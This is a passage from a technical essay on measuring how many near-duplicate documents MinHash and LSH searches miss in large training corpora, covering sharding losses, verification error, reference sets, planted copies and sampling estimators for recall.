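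A containment pass is better for finding text quoted inside a much longer document, because no choice of shingle will help there. The auditor can index runs of words from the shorter text, as the K2 Team did for benchmark items, or cut long documents into overlapping passages and search those. Of the 2,944 documents that Kocur tested after deduplication, 180 were at least half contained in the training documents. I expect containment to add the most for general web text, since web pages often quote other pages.

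Embeddings are the best choice for paraphrases, translations and badly garbled copies. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings receive similar numbers. In Silcock and colleagues' newspaper test, a neural network trained on labelled pairs far outperformed shingles. Embeddings might also help in Kocur's corpus, where a clean transcription in modernised spelling and a scan in the original spelling share so few five-word shingles that MinHash cannot connect them. But the embedding of a whole page reflects everything on it, so this pass may still miss a short quotation. A fast search through embeddings also skips some pairs, and the banding formula does not give its recall.

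A pass can use information other than the text, such as the web address. Ettinger and colleagues name repeated crawls of the same website as one source of duplicates. Comparing all pages with the same address would find many of these, even when the text has changed too much for shingles to match.

### Pairs with no chance of being compared

The formula assumes that the program compares every document's signatures with those of every other document. This is false when the program searches parts of the corpus separately, as with the 32 shards of the Olmo 3 corpus.

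Ettinger and colleagues don't say how they assigned documents to these shards. If each shard held different crawls, two versions of a page from different crawls might never be in the same shard, so the search could not compare them. If the team assigned pages by web address, two versions of the same page would always be in the same shard, but copies on different websites often would not.

If the assignment ignored content, so that two copies had a 1/32 chance of sharing a shard, a group of $n$ near-copies would occupy an expected

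$$32\left[1 - \left(\tfrac{31}{32}\right)^n\right]$$

shards. Even a perfect search within each shard would leave one copy in every shard that held any.

| Copies in the group | Expected survivors | Surplus copies removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 3% |
| 10 | 8.7 | 14% |
| 100 | 30.7 | 70% |
| 1,000 | 32.0 | 97% |

About 31 of 100 copies would therefore remain after this stage. In a large group, most copies share a shard with at least one other, which also explains how the team could delete 2.9 billion documents while comparing only about 3% of all pairs.

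Fang and colleagues found many surviving duplicates in DCLM-baseline, whose developers also searched shards separately. Near-duplicates made up 33% of the documents in a version built from a relatively small pool of web pages and 83% in a version built from 20 times as many crawl files. The larger pool probably contained more copies of each page to begin with, so sharding may not explain the whole increase.

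One way to reduce this loss is to compare shards in pairs as well as searching them one at a time, as *The Nordic Pile* (2023) describes. For 32 shards, that means 496 pairs. Shuffling the survivors into new random shards and searching again takes less computation but is only a partial remedy. In the example, it would reduce the 31 survivors to about 20. A third way is to split the work by band instead of by document, so that the search in each band still covers all the documents. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues processed five of their 20 bands at a time.

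Developers sometimes divide a corpus deliberately before searching it. The developers of the Nordic Pile searched each language separately, assuming that a language-identification program rarely labels two near-duplicates as different languages. *UltraData-Code* describes separate searches for each file extension, which would miss the same code saved under two extensions. Such divisions may lose few matches, but an auditor cannot calculate how many from the formula.

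Pairs can also lose their chance of comparison within a single part of the corpus:

- **Texts too short for a shingle.** The code search in *UltraData-Code* uses five-token shingles, so a file with four tokens has none.
- **Buckets over a size limit.** *Institutional Books* (2026) describes a search of 1.4 billion paragraphs from scanned books that skips any bucket with more than 30,000 items. This search never reached the limit. In a web corpus, a limit like this could exclude the most repeated text, and a single bucket just over the limit would contain 450 million pairs.
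- **Copies with no shared shingles.** A translation usually has a similarity of zero, and the formula then gives a probability of zero for any number of bands.

An auditor should list these exclusions separately from pairs with a low chance of selection. Weighting the found pairs can in principle account for matches with a 1% chance of selection, but not for matches with no chance.

The search in *Institutional Books* also shows that blocking can guarantee full recall under the search's own definition of a duplicate. It gives each paragraph a 128-bit code and counts two paragraphs as duplicates if their codes differ in at most five bits. It splits each code into six bands. Five differing bits can affect at most five bands, so the codes of any two duplicates must match in at least one band, and blocking keeps every such pair. The guarantee doesn't cover every pair that a reader would call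 copies, because their codes can still differ in six or more bits.

### Why the calculated recall can still be too high

Even when two documents share a block, the auditor may have entered the wrong similarity in the formula, because the program compares extracted text rather than the original pages. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found that common extraction tools often drop or corrupt equations and code, so two tools can produce different texts from the same page.

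Copies that the search misses can look like original material when an auditor merges corpora. In the Arabic collection that Alrashed and Orabona built, ArabicWeb24 kept 93.8% of its documents after deduplication, while five other sources kept 53–65%. They suggest that ArabicWeb24's developers captured material that others had dropped. Differences in text extraction could produce the same pattern by hiding copies, and so could the order of processing, because the program keeps the first copy it finds.

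A small change lowers the similarity of short documents more than that of long ones. Changing one word in the middle of a 20-word notice destroys 5 of its 16 five-word shingles and reduces the similarity between the two versions to 0.52. With 14 bands of 8, the pair has only an 8% chance of becoming a candidate. The same change in a 1,000-word article leaves a similarity of 0.99. Some faster versions of MinHash create a further problem. Steorts and Shrivastava describe one that calculates the whole signature with a single hash function and fills empty positions with values from other positions. In short texts, this can make several bands match or fail together, but the formula assumes that bands are independent.

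Using different shingles for blocking and verification can also mislead an auditor about recall. Ettinger and colleagues blocked on five-token shingles but verified on three-token shingles. Suppose a copy changes one token in every 27. Its similarity to the original is 0.80 on three-token shingles but 0.69 on five-token shingles, so its chance of becoming a candidate is 35%, not the 90% the table gives for 0.80. If the changes were all in one block, such as a new footer, the two similarities would be nearly equal and the chance would stay close to 90%.

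Verification also loses pairs if the program estimates similarity from signatures. An estimate from $k$ values has a standard error of $\sqrt{s(1-s)/k}$, or about 0.04 for a pair at 0.8 with the 112-value signatures that Alrashed and Orabona used. They accepted a pair if its estimated similarity exceeded 0.8, which requires at least 90 matching values. A pair with a true similarity of 0.80 has only about an even chance of passing, so its chance of being reported is far below the 92% in the table. At 0.85, about 7% of pairs would fail. Calculating the exact similarity of each candidate, as in SomaliWeb, avoids this loss.

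For clusters of 500 or more documents, the Olmo 3 team instead used a second round of MinHash with 200 bands of 31 hashes. A pair with similarity 0.8 has an 18% chance of passing this round, a pair at 0.85 has a 73% chance, and a pair at 0.9 is almost certain to pass. A document in a large cluster can still be linked through other copies, so the loss of documents may be much smaller than the loss of pairs. The size of this difference depends on the similarities within each cluster, which can't be calculated from the banding formula.

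## Testing the search against known duplicates

A calculated recall depends on a guess about how similar the true matches are. An auditor can test the search more directly by running it on a reference set, which is data containing matches known from another source, and counting how many of those matches it finds. The result applies to the rest of the corpus only if the known matches resemble the unknown ones.

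| Source of the known matches | What the test can measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing every pair in a small corpus | Matches that blocking lost, under the search's own definition | Copies below the threshold, and anything that changes with corpus size |
| People's labels, or outside information such as a catalogue number | Copies lost at any step | Kinds of text that nobody labelled |
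| A second program | Bugs and shortcuts in the first program | Matches that both programs miss |
| Copies that the auditor plants | Losses for a known kind of edit | Kinds of copy that the auditor did not plant |

### Comparing every pair in a small corpus

Bore and colleagues used their exhaustive comparison of 3 million documents from Common Crawl, a public web archive, to test five fast searches besides LSH. The table gives the share of near-duplicate documents that each search found at a threshold of 0.7.

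| Search | Time | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 5 days | 1.00 |
| Standard LSH pipeline | 2 hours | 0.92 |
| Prefix filter | 9 hours | 0.82 |
| Milvus, 160 candidates per document | 3 hours | 0.76 |
| Milvus, 4 candidates per document | 1.6 hours | 0.67 |
| FAISS graph, Hamming distance | 40 minutes | 0.61 |
| FAISS graph, Jaccard distance | 2.3 hours | 0.51 |

The prefix filter looks for candidates using each document's rarest shingles. Milvus, a database, takes a limited number of candidates from LSH buckets. FAISS, a software library, can link each document to its neighbours in a graph and search by following the links. Its search with Jaccard distance took longer than LSH and still missed almost half of the near-duplicates.

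The 0.92 recall for LSH is measured over documents, and recall over pairs could be much lower. A document with several earlier copies counts as found if the search matches it to any one of them. If the search had an independent 60% chance of detecting each pair, it would find 94% of the documents with three earlier copies but miss 40% of the pairs.

The exhaustive comparison also relied on signatures of 112 MinHash values, so the reference set can omit pairs whose similarity those signatures underestimate. The 0.92 therefore accounts for pairs lost to blocking but not for errors in estimating similarity.

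*SEDD*, which describes a deduplication program for graphics processors, reports a better result from a similar test. A comparison of every pair among 1 million news articles at a threshold of 0.8 found 289,229 duplicate documents. The program found 281,355 of these, or 97.3%, and a slower LSH program found about 99.8%. Both programs used 16 bands of 8, which keep 95% of pairs with a similarity of exactly 0.8. Bore and colleagues don't report their bands, but 112 values are enough for 14 bands of 8, which would keep only 56% of pairs at exactly 0.7. Much of the difference between the two tests may come from where the threshold falls on the banding curve, so an auditor using other settings can't rely on either figure.

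In their tests on about 30 million documents, Bore and colleagues used the LSH pipeline's results as the reference. Their own system, FOLD, found 94% of the LSH pipeline's duplicates in two of the four corpora, 95% in another and 97% in Common Crawl. If LSH itself found 92% of all near-duplicates, FOLD is certain to have found only

$$0.94 \times 0.92 \approx 0.86 \quad\text{to}\quad 0.97 \times 0.92 \approx 0.89$$

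of them. It may have found all, some or none of the 8% that LSH missed, so its recall could be anywhere from 86% to 94% in the corpora with the lowest figure, and from 89% to 97% in Common Crawl.

Even these ranges assume that the 92% holds at the larger scale. The probability that LSH keeps a pair of a given similarity doesn't depend on corpus size. But a larger corpus may contain a different mix of similarities and more copies of each document. Recall can also vary greatly between corpora of the same size. At 30 million documents, the FAISS search with Jaccard distance had a recall relative to LSH of 0.82 on news articles and 0.10 on LM1B, a collection of much shorter texts.

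### Why a small sample misleads

An auditor with billions of documents might draw a random 1% of them and compare every pair in the sample. The auditor can find a duplicate pair only if both documents are in the sample, and the chance of that is 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000. Large groups of copies are much more likely than small ones to have at least two copies in the sample.

| Copies in the group | Chance that a 1% sample contains at least two |
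|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 26% |
| 1,000 | >99.9% |

Suppose a corpus has a million groups of 2 copies and 100 groups of 100. The large groups are 0.01% of the total. In a 1% sample, about 100 of the small groups and 26 of the large ones would still have two or more members, so large groups would make up a fifth of the groups the auditor can see. Cluster recall estimated from this sample would therefore give large groups far more weight than they have in the corpus.

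Pair recall is less affected, because every pair has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of being in the sample. But the sample would contain only about 150 matching pairs, a third of them from the 26 large groups. Matches within one group tend to resemble each other, so the estimate would be less certain than one based on 150 independent pairs.

Searching only a sample of a corpus can miss most of its duplicates. Arakelyan, Avetisyan and colleagues (2026), in *From Zero to Hero*, removed 22.4% of the documents in a corpus of Armenian news as exact or near copies. When they searched a 1% sample on its own, they found duplicates among only 0.8% of its documents. Yang, Aldape and Millidge (2026), in *PUFFER*, processed 2.5 billion documents in 100 batches of about 25 million, comparing each batch with itself and with all the earlier ones. They removed about 2% of the first batch and about 40% of the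 last. The share of duplicates within each batch stayed roughly constant, so searching any one batch alone would have found little of the duplication. Some of the 40% may be false matches, because their program removes a document as soon as one band matches, without verification.

Sampling whole groups keeps pairs together, but it can still distort the proportion of duplicates. *SEDD* used this method. Duplicates made up 7% of its sample of 100,000 articles and 29% of its sample of a million, while its program flagged 18% of the full collection of 30 million.

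A better design is to draw a small random sample of documents and compare each one with the whole corpus. For 1,000 documents and a corpus the size of Olmo 3's after exact deduplication, this takes about $1.3 \times 10^{13}$ comparisons, or two weeks on one machine at the speed that Bore and colleagues measured. The auditor then sees every match that each sampled document has in the corpus. The share of these matches that the search found estimates pair recall for the whole corpus. To estimate cluster recall, the auditor must weight each document by one divided by the size of its group, because a group of 100 has 100 chances of entering the sample. This recommendation follows from the arithmetic, not from a published test.

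### Duplicates that people have identified

To find out how many copies fall outside the search's definition of a duplicate, an auditor needs matches identified by people or known from information other than the text.

NEWS-COPY, a newspaper collection by Silcock and colleagues, is such a set, with 27,210 articles and 122,876 duplicate pairs. Newspapers print a wire story within a day or so of its release, so for the test data the researchers took every front-page article that 973 newspapers printed on a few randomly chosen days. This kept most groups of copies whole and left few enough articles for people to check them all. The final test set held 14,211 articles from 1930 and 1974, and 54,996 of the roughly 101 million possible pairs were duplicates.

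The table splits the agreement scores given earlier by year and adds a fourth method.

| Method | Both years | 1930 | 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSH | 73.7 | 57.8 | 85.7 |
| Shingle overlap, every pair | 75.0 | 44.7 | 88.6 |
| Neural network | 91.5 | 86.1 | 95.7 |
| Neural network, with a second network to recheck the closest pairs | 93.7 | 90.4 | 96.7 |

False links lower these scores as well as missed ones, so the scores are not recall, but they do show how strongly performance depends on text quality. Shingle overlap scored 44 points higher for 1974 than for 1930, and the team attributes the higher scores for 1974 to cleaner scans. Ordinary web pages contain few scanning errors, so losses in a web audit are unlikely to be as large as those for 1930.

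The 2022 study's LSH search used only 10 hash functions. Zhang, Vallis and colleagues (2023), in *RETSim*, later retuned MinHash on the same test and raised its score from 73.7 to 78.3. This narrowed the gap between hashing and neural methods, but their own small neural network, RETSim, still scored higher, at 83.1, when it compared passages instead of whole articles. Silcock and colleagues had trained their network, which scored 91.5, on similar newspaper articles, so a network without that training may do worse.

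The human labels contain some errors too. Silcock and colleagues reviewed 50 pairs that their network had apparently missed and found that 4 were mislabeled. Zhang and colleagues report that many of RETSim's apparent false matches looked like real near-duplicates.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a standard LSH search on 100,000 records of scholarly articles, half of them duplicates. Recall was 90.2%, but half of the duplicates were exact copies. If the search found all the exact copies, it found only about 80% of the near-duplicates.

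Labelled sets are often too small to estimate recall precisely. *Epstein Files Engine* (2026) describes a tool that helps journalists find duplicate pages in the US government's files on Jeffrey Epstein. One person labelled a sample of page pairs, which gave an estimated recall of 86%, with a 95% interval from 69% to 100%. The tool could therefore have missed almost none of the duplicates or nearly a third of them.

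Information from outside the text can replace some of this labelling. Two library records with the same catalogue number, or two patents from the same original filing, are likely to be copies whether or not their words match. A test set built this way can also include garbled copies that a reader would overlook.

### Checking one program against another

Arakelyan and colleagues checked their search of Armenian news against two other programs. The first, datasketch, used the same shingles, bands and threshold as the original search. It found 449 duplicates in the 1% sample of 57,801 documents. The full search had flagged 430 of them, or 95.8%. The team describes the other 19 as pairs near the threshold.

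The team then ran NVIDIA's NeMo Curator on the full corpus with the same number of bands but different shingles. NeMo Curator flagged 23.5% of the documents, close to the 22.4% flagged by the team's own program. On a sample of 100,000, the two programs made the same decision for 99.2% of documents but formed exactly the same group in only 71.9% of cases. Groups that both programs found had a median similarity of 0.79, above the threshold of 0.72, while groups that only one found had a median of 0.62. The results therefore differed mainly below the threshold, where LSH finds pairs by chance.

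This agreement makes a serious programming error unlikely, but the 95.8% is not an estimate of recall. The 449 duplicates are ones an LSH search could detect, so they are easier to find than average. The full search could also flag a sampled document because of a copy outside the sample, even if it missed the copy inside.

The bias can be large. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 matches, 500 with a 95% chance of becoming candidates and 500 with a 10% chance. Each run will find about 525 of them, a recall of 53%. If a second run uses different hash functions, it will also find about 525, including about 456 that the first run found. Each run will therefore find about 87% of the matches the other finds, even though it misses nearly half of all matches. If both runs use the same hash functions, they will find exactly the same matches, whatever their recall.

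A second program can still reveal shortcuts that make the first miss duplicates. *SEDD* reports that its program found 97% of the duplicates that NeMo Curator found in 365 million web documents, while NeMo Curator found only 90% of SEDD's. One likely reason is that NeMo Curator, as the paper describes it, compares a single document in each bucket with the rest, while SEDD compares every pair. An auditor should report agreement in both directions, because one figure alone can hide these missed duplicates.

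Yang and colleagues tested only whether the index in their program, PUFFER, makes the same decisions as the LSH rule it implements. They generated 200 near-duplicates with a similarity of 0.90 and 2,000 documents that shared no shingles with anything else. PUFFER followed the LSH rule and produced no false matches. With 16 bands of 8, the setting in their other tests, LSH keeps 99.99% of pairs at 0.90. The test contained no pairs that LSH was likely to miss, so it was a reasonable check of the software but provides no evidence about recall on real duplicates.

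The second program has to use a different method from LSH to find what LSH misses. Silcock and colleagues ran both hashing and their neural network on about 13 million online news articles. Hashing put 81,994 articles into duplicate groups, and the network put 902,019. The researchers read a sample of 50 groups that only the network had found and judged 20% of them false. Most of the extra groups were therefore real, and hashing had missed far more duplicates than it found. In Kocur's Polish corpus, MinHash removed only 418 of the 298,102 documents, but the later containment test flagged about 6% of a sample. Running MinHash again with the same settings would have revealed almost none of this overlap.

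### Planting copies

An auditor can also create known matches by adding exact or altered copies of documents to the corpus. Exact copies are the simplest test. Bore and colleagues added 100,000 documents to each index and searched for the same documents. FOLD returned the document itself 98.7% of the time, but the FAISS search with Jaccard distance did so only 16.8% of the time. A search that fails this test needs repair before anyone measures its recall on altered copies.

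For edited copies, the result depends heavily on the edits. Zhang and colleagues made about 400,000 altered texts from Wikipedia articles in 41 languages, with random typos, changed words, and moved or deleted sentences. A method succeeded if it ranked the original text first. The whole-document version of RETSim succeeded 98% of the time and MinHash 54%, though MinHash again used only 10 hash functions.

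On the real newspaper copies, the order reversed, with MinHash scoring 78.3 and the same version of RETSim scoring 70.4. The developers had trained RETSim on the kinds of edit they planted. In many of the newspaper pairs, however, one article is much longer than the other, and the whole-document version handles those pairs poorly.

A more recent test supports the same conclusion. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), current embedding models caught 46–75% of news reports that a language model had rewritten, and the paper's own score caught 91%, with each method set to flag 5% of a comparison set. Human labellers also found 63 real pairs of reports that came from the same source, but the paper's score, at a fixed cut-off, flagged only 11 of these as copies. Reports can share a source without sharing much text, so the other 52 are not all failures, but the 91% would be a poor guide to recall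 on such pairs. *LSHBloom* reports a similar limit in its test on 50,000 scientific documents, where the artificial duplicates mainly imitate the results of web scraping.

The following protocol would suit a web corpus, though it is not an established standard. It is based on these tests and on reasoning about where searches miss duplicate pairs.

1. Draw 1,000 original pages at random from the raw data, and make one altered copy of each. Making ten copies of 100 pages would provide less information, because copies of the same page tend to succeed or fail together.
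2. Use several kinds of edit at several strengths, and record which copy received which edit.
3. Add the copies before text extraction, each with its own web address, and let the pipeline assign them to shards. If the auditor adds them later, the test will skip any losses from extraction, filtering and sharding.
4. Fix the search settings before the test. An auditor who uses planted copies to tune the settings needs a fresh batch to measure recall.
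5. Count a copy as found only if the search links it to its original, and record the step at which each missing copy dropped out. Then remove all the planted copies from the corpus.

Suppose the search finds 930 of the 1,000 copies. With $\hat p = 0.93$, $n = 1{,}000$ and $z = 1.96$, the Wilson interval, a standard 95% interval for a binomial proportion, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}} = 0.912 \text{ to } 0.944$$

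This interval accounts for random variation in the choice of pages and hash functions, but not for a poor choice of edits. The 930 might break down as follows. This breakdown is close to what 14 bands of 8 would produce on long pages with five-word shingles.

| Edit | Planted | Found | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New footer | 250 | 250 | 100% | 98–100% |
| One word in 100 changed | 250 | 249 | 99.6% | 98–99.9% |
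| One word in 50 changed | 250 | 240 | 96% | 93–98% |
| Last quarter removed | 250 | 191 | 76% | 71–81% |

The 93% figure depends on the auditor planting equal numbers of each kind of copy. If half of the real copies in the corpus were pages missing their last quarter, and the rest were split evenly among the other three kinds, recall would be about 87%. If many were short quotations inside long pages, recall could be far lower, and the table would not show it.

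Auditors can best choose which edits to plant by studying real copies that an earlier search missed. Silcock and colleagues examined the 50 pairs that their network had apparently missed. Of these, 16 included a very badly scanned article, 15 had an article without its opening paragraphs, and 9 had an article with much of its text cut. An auditor of scanned newspapers could plant those defects in similar proportions. An auditor of a web corpus would first need to collect missed copies from the web, using a different search method or outside information such as web addresses.

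## Sampling the pairs that blocking rejected

Planted copies test a search only on the edits that an auditor thought of. The real missed matches are among the pairs that blocking rejected. Drawing some of those pairs at random, labeling them and scaling up the result fails at web scale, because matches are far too rare among the rejected pairs. An auditor can do better by drawing likely matches more often, or by sampling a few documents and searching the whole corpus for copies of each.

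### Why a random sample finds nothing

Winkler looked for a way to sample the rejected pairs in a duplicate search of the 2000 US census. Matching its 300 million records against each other involves about $10^{17}$ pairs. The blocking passes could find more than 99% of the matches, and only about one in $10^{11}$ of the remaining pairs was a match. A person labelling one pair every ten seconds, day and night, would need about 32,000 years on average to find each match.

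A program can label pairs much faster. At the 10 million comparisons per second that Bore and colleagues reached, it would find a match about every three hours. This helps an auditor who defines a match by a similarity threshold, but it did not help Winkler, because some true matches had only a partly matching first name in common. An overwhelming number of non-matches did too, so no program could tell them apart. Winkler instead estimated the missed matches from the overlap between blocking passes.

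Matches could be just as rare among the rejected pairs of a web corpus. If blocking missed a billion matching pairs in the Olmo 3 corpus, they would make up one in every 80 billion pairs in the corpus.

A sample with no matches still gives an upper bound. If a share $p$ of the rejected pairs are matches, a random sample of $n$ pairs contains none with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 5%:

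$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Multiplying $3/n$ by the number of rejected pairs gives an upper bound on the number of missed matches. The table shows the bound after 10,000 labels without a match.

| Collection | Rejected pairs | Upper bound on missed matches | Estimate from other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
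| Frame of 176,000 business records | $1.55 \times 10^{10}$ | 4.65 million | 169 |
| 2000 census against itself | $10^{17}$ | $3 \times 10^{13}$ | about $10^6$ |
| Olmo 3 corpus after exact deduplication | $8 \times 10^{19}$ | $2.4 \times 10^{16}$ | unknown |

These bounds are too loose to be useful. Blocking kept 3,050 matches in the business frame, so if it missed as many as 4.65 million, blocking recall could be as low as 0.07%. To guarantee a recall of at least 90%, the auditor would have to label about 137 million rejected pairs and find no matches.

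If the sample contains matches, the accuracy of the estimate depends on how many there are, not on the number of labels. *Sampling Procedures for Assessing Accuracy of Record Linkage* (Smith, Gammon and colleagues, 2016) describes inverse sampling, in which reviewers keep labelling until they have found a fixed number of the cases they are counting. For a standard error of 10% of the estimate, that number is about 102. If one pair in $10^{11}$ is a match, finding 102 takes about $10^{13}$ labels. That is too many for people to produce, but a program could do it in 12 days on one machine.

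### Splitting the pairs into strata

Stratified sampling divides the pairs into groups, called strata, samples each group separately and adds up the results. It helps most when matches are concentrated in a small stratum. LSH produces such a stratum as a by-product, because similar documents tend to share a bucket.

Lee, Ng and Shim (2011), in *Similarity Join Size Estimation using Locality Sensitive Hashing*, use this idea to estimate how many pairs in a database exceed a similarity threshold. Databases need such estimates to plan queries. Their method, LSH-SS, puts the pairs that share a bucket in stratum $H$ and all other pairs in stratum $L$. Let $N_H$ and $N_L$ be the sizes of the strata, $m_H$ and $m_L$ the numbers of pairs drawn from them, and $x_H$ and $x_L$ the numbers of true pairs (those above the threshold) among the draws. With ordinary random sampling in both strata, the estimated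 number of true pairs is

$$\hat J = \hat J_H + \hat J_L = N_H\frac{x_H}{m_H} + N_L\frac{x_L}{m_L}$$

The two samples are independent, so their variances add. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the shares of true pairs in $H$ and $L$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat J) = N_H^2\,\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{m_H} + N_L^2\,\frac{\beta(1-\beta)}{m_L}$$

An auditor who treats the same-bucket pairs as the candidates can estimate blocking recall as $\hat J_H / \hat J$.

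Lee and colleagues report the actual shares for records from DBLP, a computer science bibliography. At a threshold of 0.9 on cosine similarity, which compares weighted word counts, 4% of the same-bucket pairs were true pairs, compared with 1.3 in 100 million of the other pairs. A single hash table, equivalent to one band, found 86% of all true pairs at that threshold but only 21% at 0.7.

These figures describe a set of 34,000 records, which has about 578 million pairs. The proportions imply that only about 1,100 of those pairs shared a bucket, so a program could check them all and would find about 45 true pairs. Seven or eight more true pairs are among the other 578 million. Nearly all the uncertainty about recall therefore comes from stratum $L$.

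The standard error of $\hat J_L$, as a fraction of its true value, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\beta}{m_L\,\beta}}$$

To get the standard error down to 10%, the auditor would have to draw 7.7 billion pairs, 13 times as many as the collection contains. Even a standard error of 50%, which would leave recall anywhere from about 80% to 92%, would require about 308 million draws, so it would be simpler to compare every pair.

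Lee and colleagues illustrate the problem with a stratum of a million pairs that contains one true pair. A sample of ten pairs almost always misses it, and the estimate is 0. About one sample in 100,000 includes the true pair, and the estimate is then 100,000. The estimates average out to the correct value of 1 over many samples, but no single estimate is close to it.

LSH-SS solves this by not scaling up its count when true pairs are too rare. It draws from $L$ until it has found about $\log_2 n$ true pairs, where $n$ is the number of records, or has made $n$ draws. If it runs out of draws first, it adds only the true pairs it saw. In the DBLP example it would almost certainly see none, and its total would be 45 instead of about 53. That 14% error is acceptable for planning a database query, but an auditor needs to estimate the missing pairs, and leaving them out makes recall look like 100%.

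Lee and colleagues also tried partial scaling, which multiplies the scaled-up estimate by a constant between 0 and 1. Full scaling overestimated the total by 100–900% at high thresholds, and a constant of one half still overestimated it by 16–437%.

An auditor can get more out of stratification by dividing the rejected pairs further, for example by running a second, looser search and treating the pairs that only this search selects as a separate stratum. Suppose the main search found 900,000 matches and the looser one adds 10 million pairs. The auditor labels a random sample of 2,000 added pairs and finds 100 matches, or 5%. This implies about 500,000 missed matches among the added pairs, with a 95% interval of roughly 400,000 to 600,000. The main search's recall is therefore at most about 64%, or 69% if the added pairs contain only 400,000 matches. It could be much lower, because both searches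 may have rejected other matches. This design is based on arithmetic rather than a published test on web text.

### Drawing likely matches more often

In importance sampling, the auditor gives pairs that look more like matches a higher chance of selection, then weights each label to correct for the unequal chances. If a pair is 100 times as likely to be selected as under uniform sampling, its label counts for one hundredth as much.

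Let $N$ be the number of pairs in the pool, $q_t$ the probability of selecting the pair drawn at step $t$, $y_t = 1$ if that pair is a match, and $\hat y_t = 1$ if the search reported it. Then

$$\hat R = \frac{\sum_t w_t\, y_t\, \hat y_t}{\sum_t w_t\, y_t}, \qquad w_t = \frac{1/N}{q_t}$$

The numerator estimates the share of all pairs that are reported matches, and the denominator estimates the share that are matches, whether reported or not. Non-matches have $y_t = 0$ and add nothing to either sum, so labeling them does not directly contribute to the estimate.

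The best selection probabilities depend on which pairs are matches, which is what the auditor is trying to find out. Marchant and Rubinstein (2017), in *In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS*, therefore adapt the probabilities as labels come in. Their program, OASIS, works in five steps:

1. Group the pairs by similarity score, usually into 30 to 60 strata.
2. Guess the share of matches in each stratum from the scores.
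3. Choose a stratum, giving preference to those that should reduce the error most, and draw a pair from it at random.
4. Ask a person to label the pair, and update the estimated share for that stratum.
5. Recalculate the selection probabilities and repeat.

For recall, their formula for the best sampling probabilities makes the chance of drawing a rejected pair proportional to $R\sqrt{\pi}$ and that of drawing a reported pair proportional to $(1-R)\sqrt{\pi}$, where $R$ is recall and $\pi$ is the pair's probability of being a match. If recall is 0.9, the program should draw a rejected pair nine times as often as a reported pair that is equally likely to match.

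Marchant and Rubinstein report that OASIS needed up to 83% fewer labels than existing methods for the same accuracy. This result is for estimating the F-measure, which combines precision and recall, so the saving for recall alone may differ. The saving also depended on how rare matches were. Their most unbalanced pool had 3,381 non-matches for every match. On a set of citations with 48 non-matches per match, OASIS was merely competitive with the other methods.

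In a later paper, Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, extend the method to more measures, add confidence intervals, and show how many labels ordinary random sampling needs. If matches are a share $\epsilon$ of the pool, estimating recall with a standard error of $w$ takes about

$$n = \frac{R(1-R)}{w^2\,\epsilon}$$

labels. For a recall of 0.9 and a standard error of two points, this is $225/\epsilon$. A pool with one match per 3,400 pairs would need about 765,000 labels, and a pool with one per billion would need 225 billion. The paper's adaptive method used 2,000 labels in its main comparison. It had the smallest error in the F-measure, or tied for it, on all but one of the datasets. On a set of product listings, random sampling had at least ten times the mean squared error of the methods that favour likely matches.

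None of these experiments was close to web scale. The largest pool had 676,267 pairs, and OASIS needs a similarity score for every pair in its pool. If an auditor who can't score $10^{19}$ pairs limited the pool to candidate pairs, the estimate would converge to the recall among candidates and ignore every match that blocking dropped. The 2017 paper warns that filtering with blocking "injects hidden bias into estimates".

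The weights cause a further problem when matches occur among pairs that the program rarely samples. For example, an auditor might have a pool of 10 million pairs, of which 10,000 have high scores, and sample 500 high-scoring pairs and 500 of the rest to label. Each labeled high-scoring pair then represents 20 pairs, while each labeled low-scoring pair represents 19,980.

Among the 500 high-scoring labels are 250 matches, of which the search reported 225. These scale up to 5,000 matches, 4,500 of them found. If none of the low-scoring labels is a match, the estimated recall is 90%. If a single one is a match that the search missed, the estimate becomes

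$$\frac{4{,}500}{5{,}000 + 19{,}980} \approx 18\%$$

If the low-scoring pairs contain 1,000 missed matches, the true recall is 75%. A sample of 500 of these pairs has only about a 5% chance of including any of those matches. About 95 audits in 100 would therefore report a recall near 90%, and the other five would report about 18% or less, so none would be close to the true value. The usual confidence interval would not reveal the error in the 95 audits that sampled no low-scoring match, because it would run from about 86% to 93%.

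OASIS limits the damage by mixing in a small share of uniform draws. In the 2017 experiments this share was one in 1,000, so every pair could enter the sample and no weight could exceed 1,000. The mixing guarantees that the estimate approaches the true value as labels accumulate, but it doesn't show whether the auditor has enough labels. An auditor who finds no matches in a low-scoring region should therefore apply the rule of three to that region separately. In the example, 500 labels without a match are consistent with up to about 60,000 missed matches, so recall could be as low as 7%.

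### Sampling documents or list items

The design suggested earlier, comparing a few random documents with the whole corpus, also works for items from a list. *On the Problem of Matching Lists by Samples* (1959) treats it as a simple case of random sampling, in which a sample from one list is matched against the whole of the other.

For 500 items and a corpus of 5 billion documents, the number of comparisons is

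$$500 \times 5 \times 10^9 = 2.5 \times 10^{12}$$

This takes one machine about three days at the speed Bore and colleagues measured. Comparing every pair within the corpus would take 5 million times as long.

That speed applies to short signatures of whole documents, which can't detect a benchmark question quoted on a long page. For containment, the auditor can put every shingle of the 500 items in one index, read through the corpus once, and look up each document's shingles. This gives the exact containment of every item in every document, since an item that shares no shingles with a document has a containment of zero.

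If people decide what counts as a copy, they also have to read the search results. Labeling the 20 most similar documents for each of 500 items takes 10,000 labels, or about 83 hours at 30 seconds each. This leaves out copies ranked below the top 20, so reviewers should read further for any item whose twentieth result is still a match. The exhaustive search must not use the blocking under test, or it will miss the same copies that the blocking misses.

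For the same number of comparisons, sampling documents and sampling random pairs find the same number of matching pairs on average, and the random pairs are less likely to come from the same few groups. But sampling documents lets the program read the corpus once instead of fetching trillions of pairs in random order. Reviewers can then concentrate on the closest results, and the auditor can also estimate the recall of documents and clusters.

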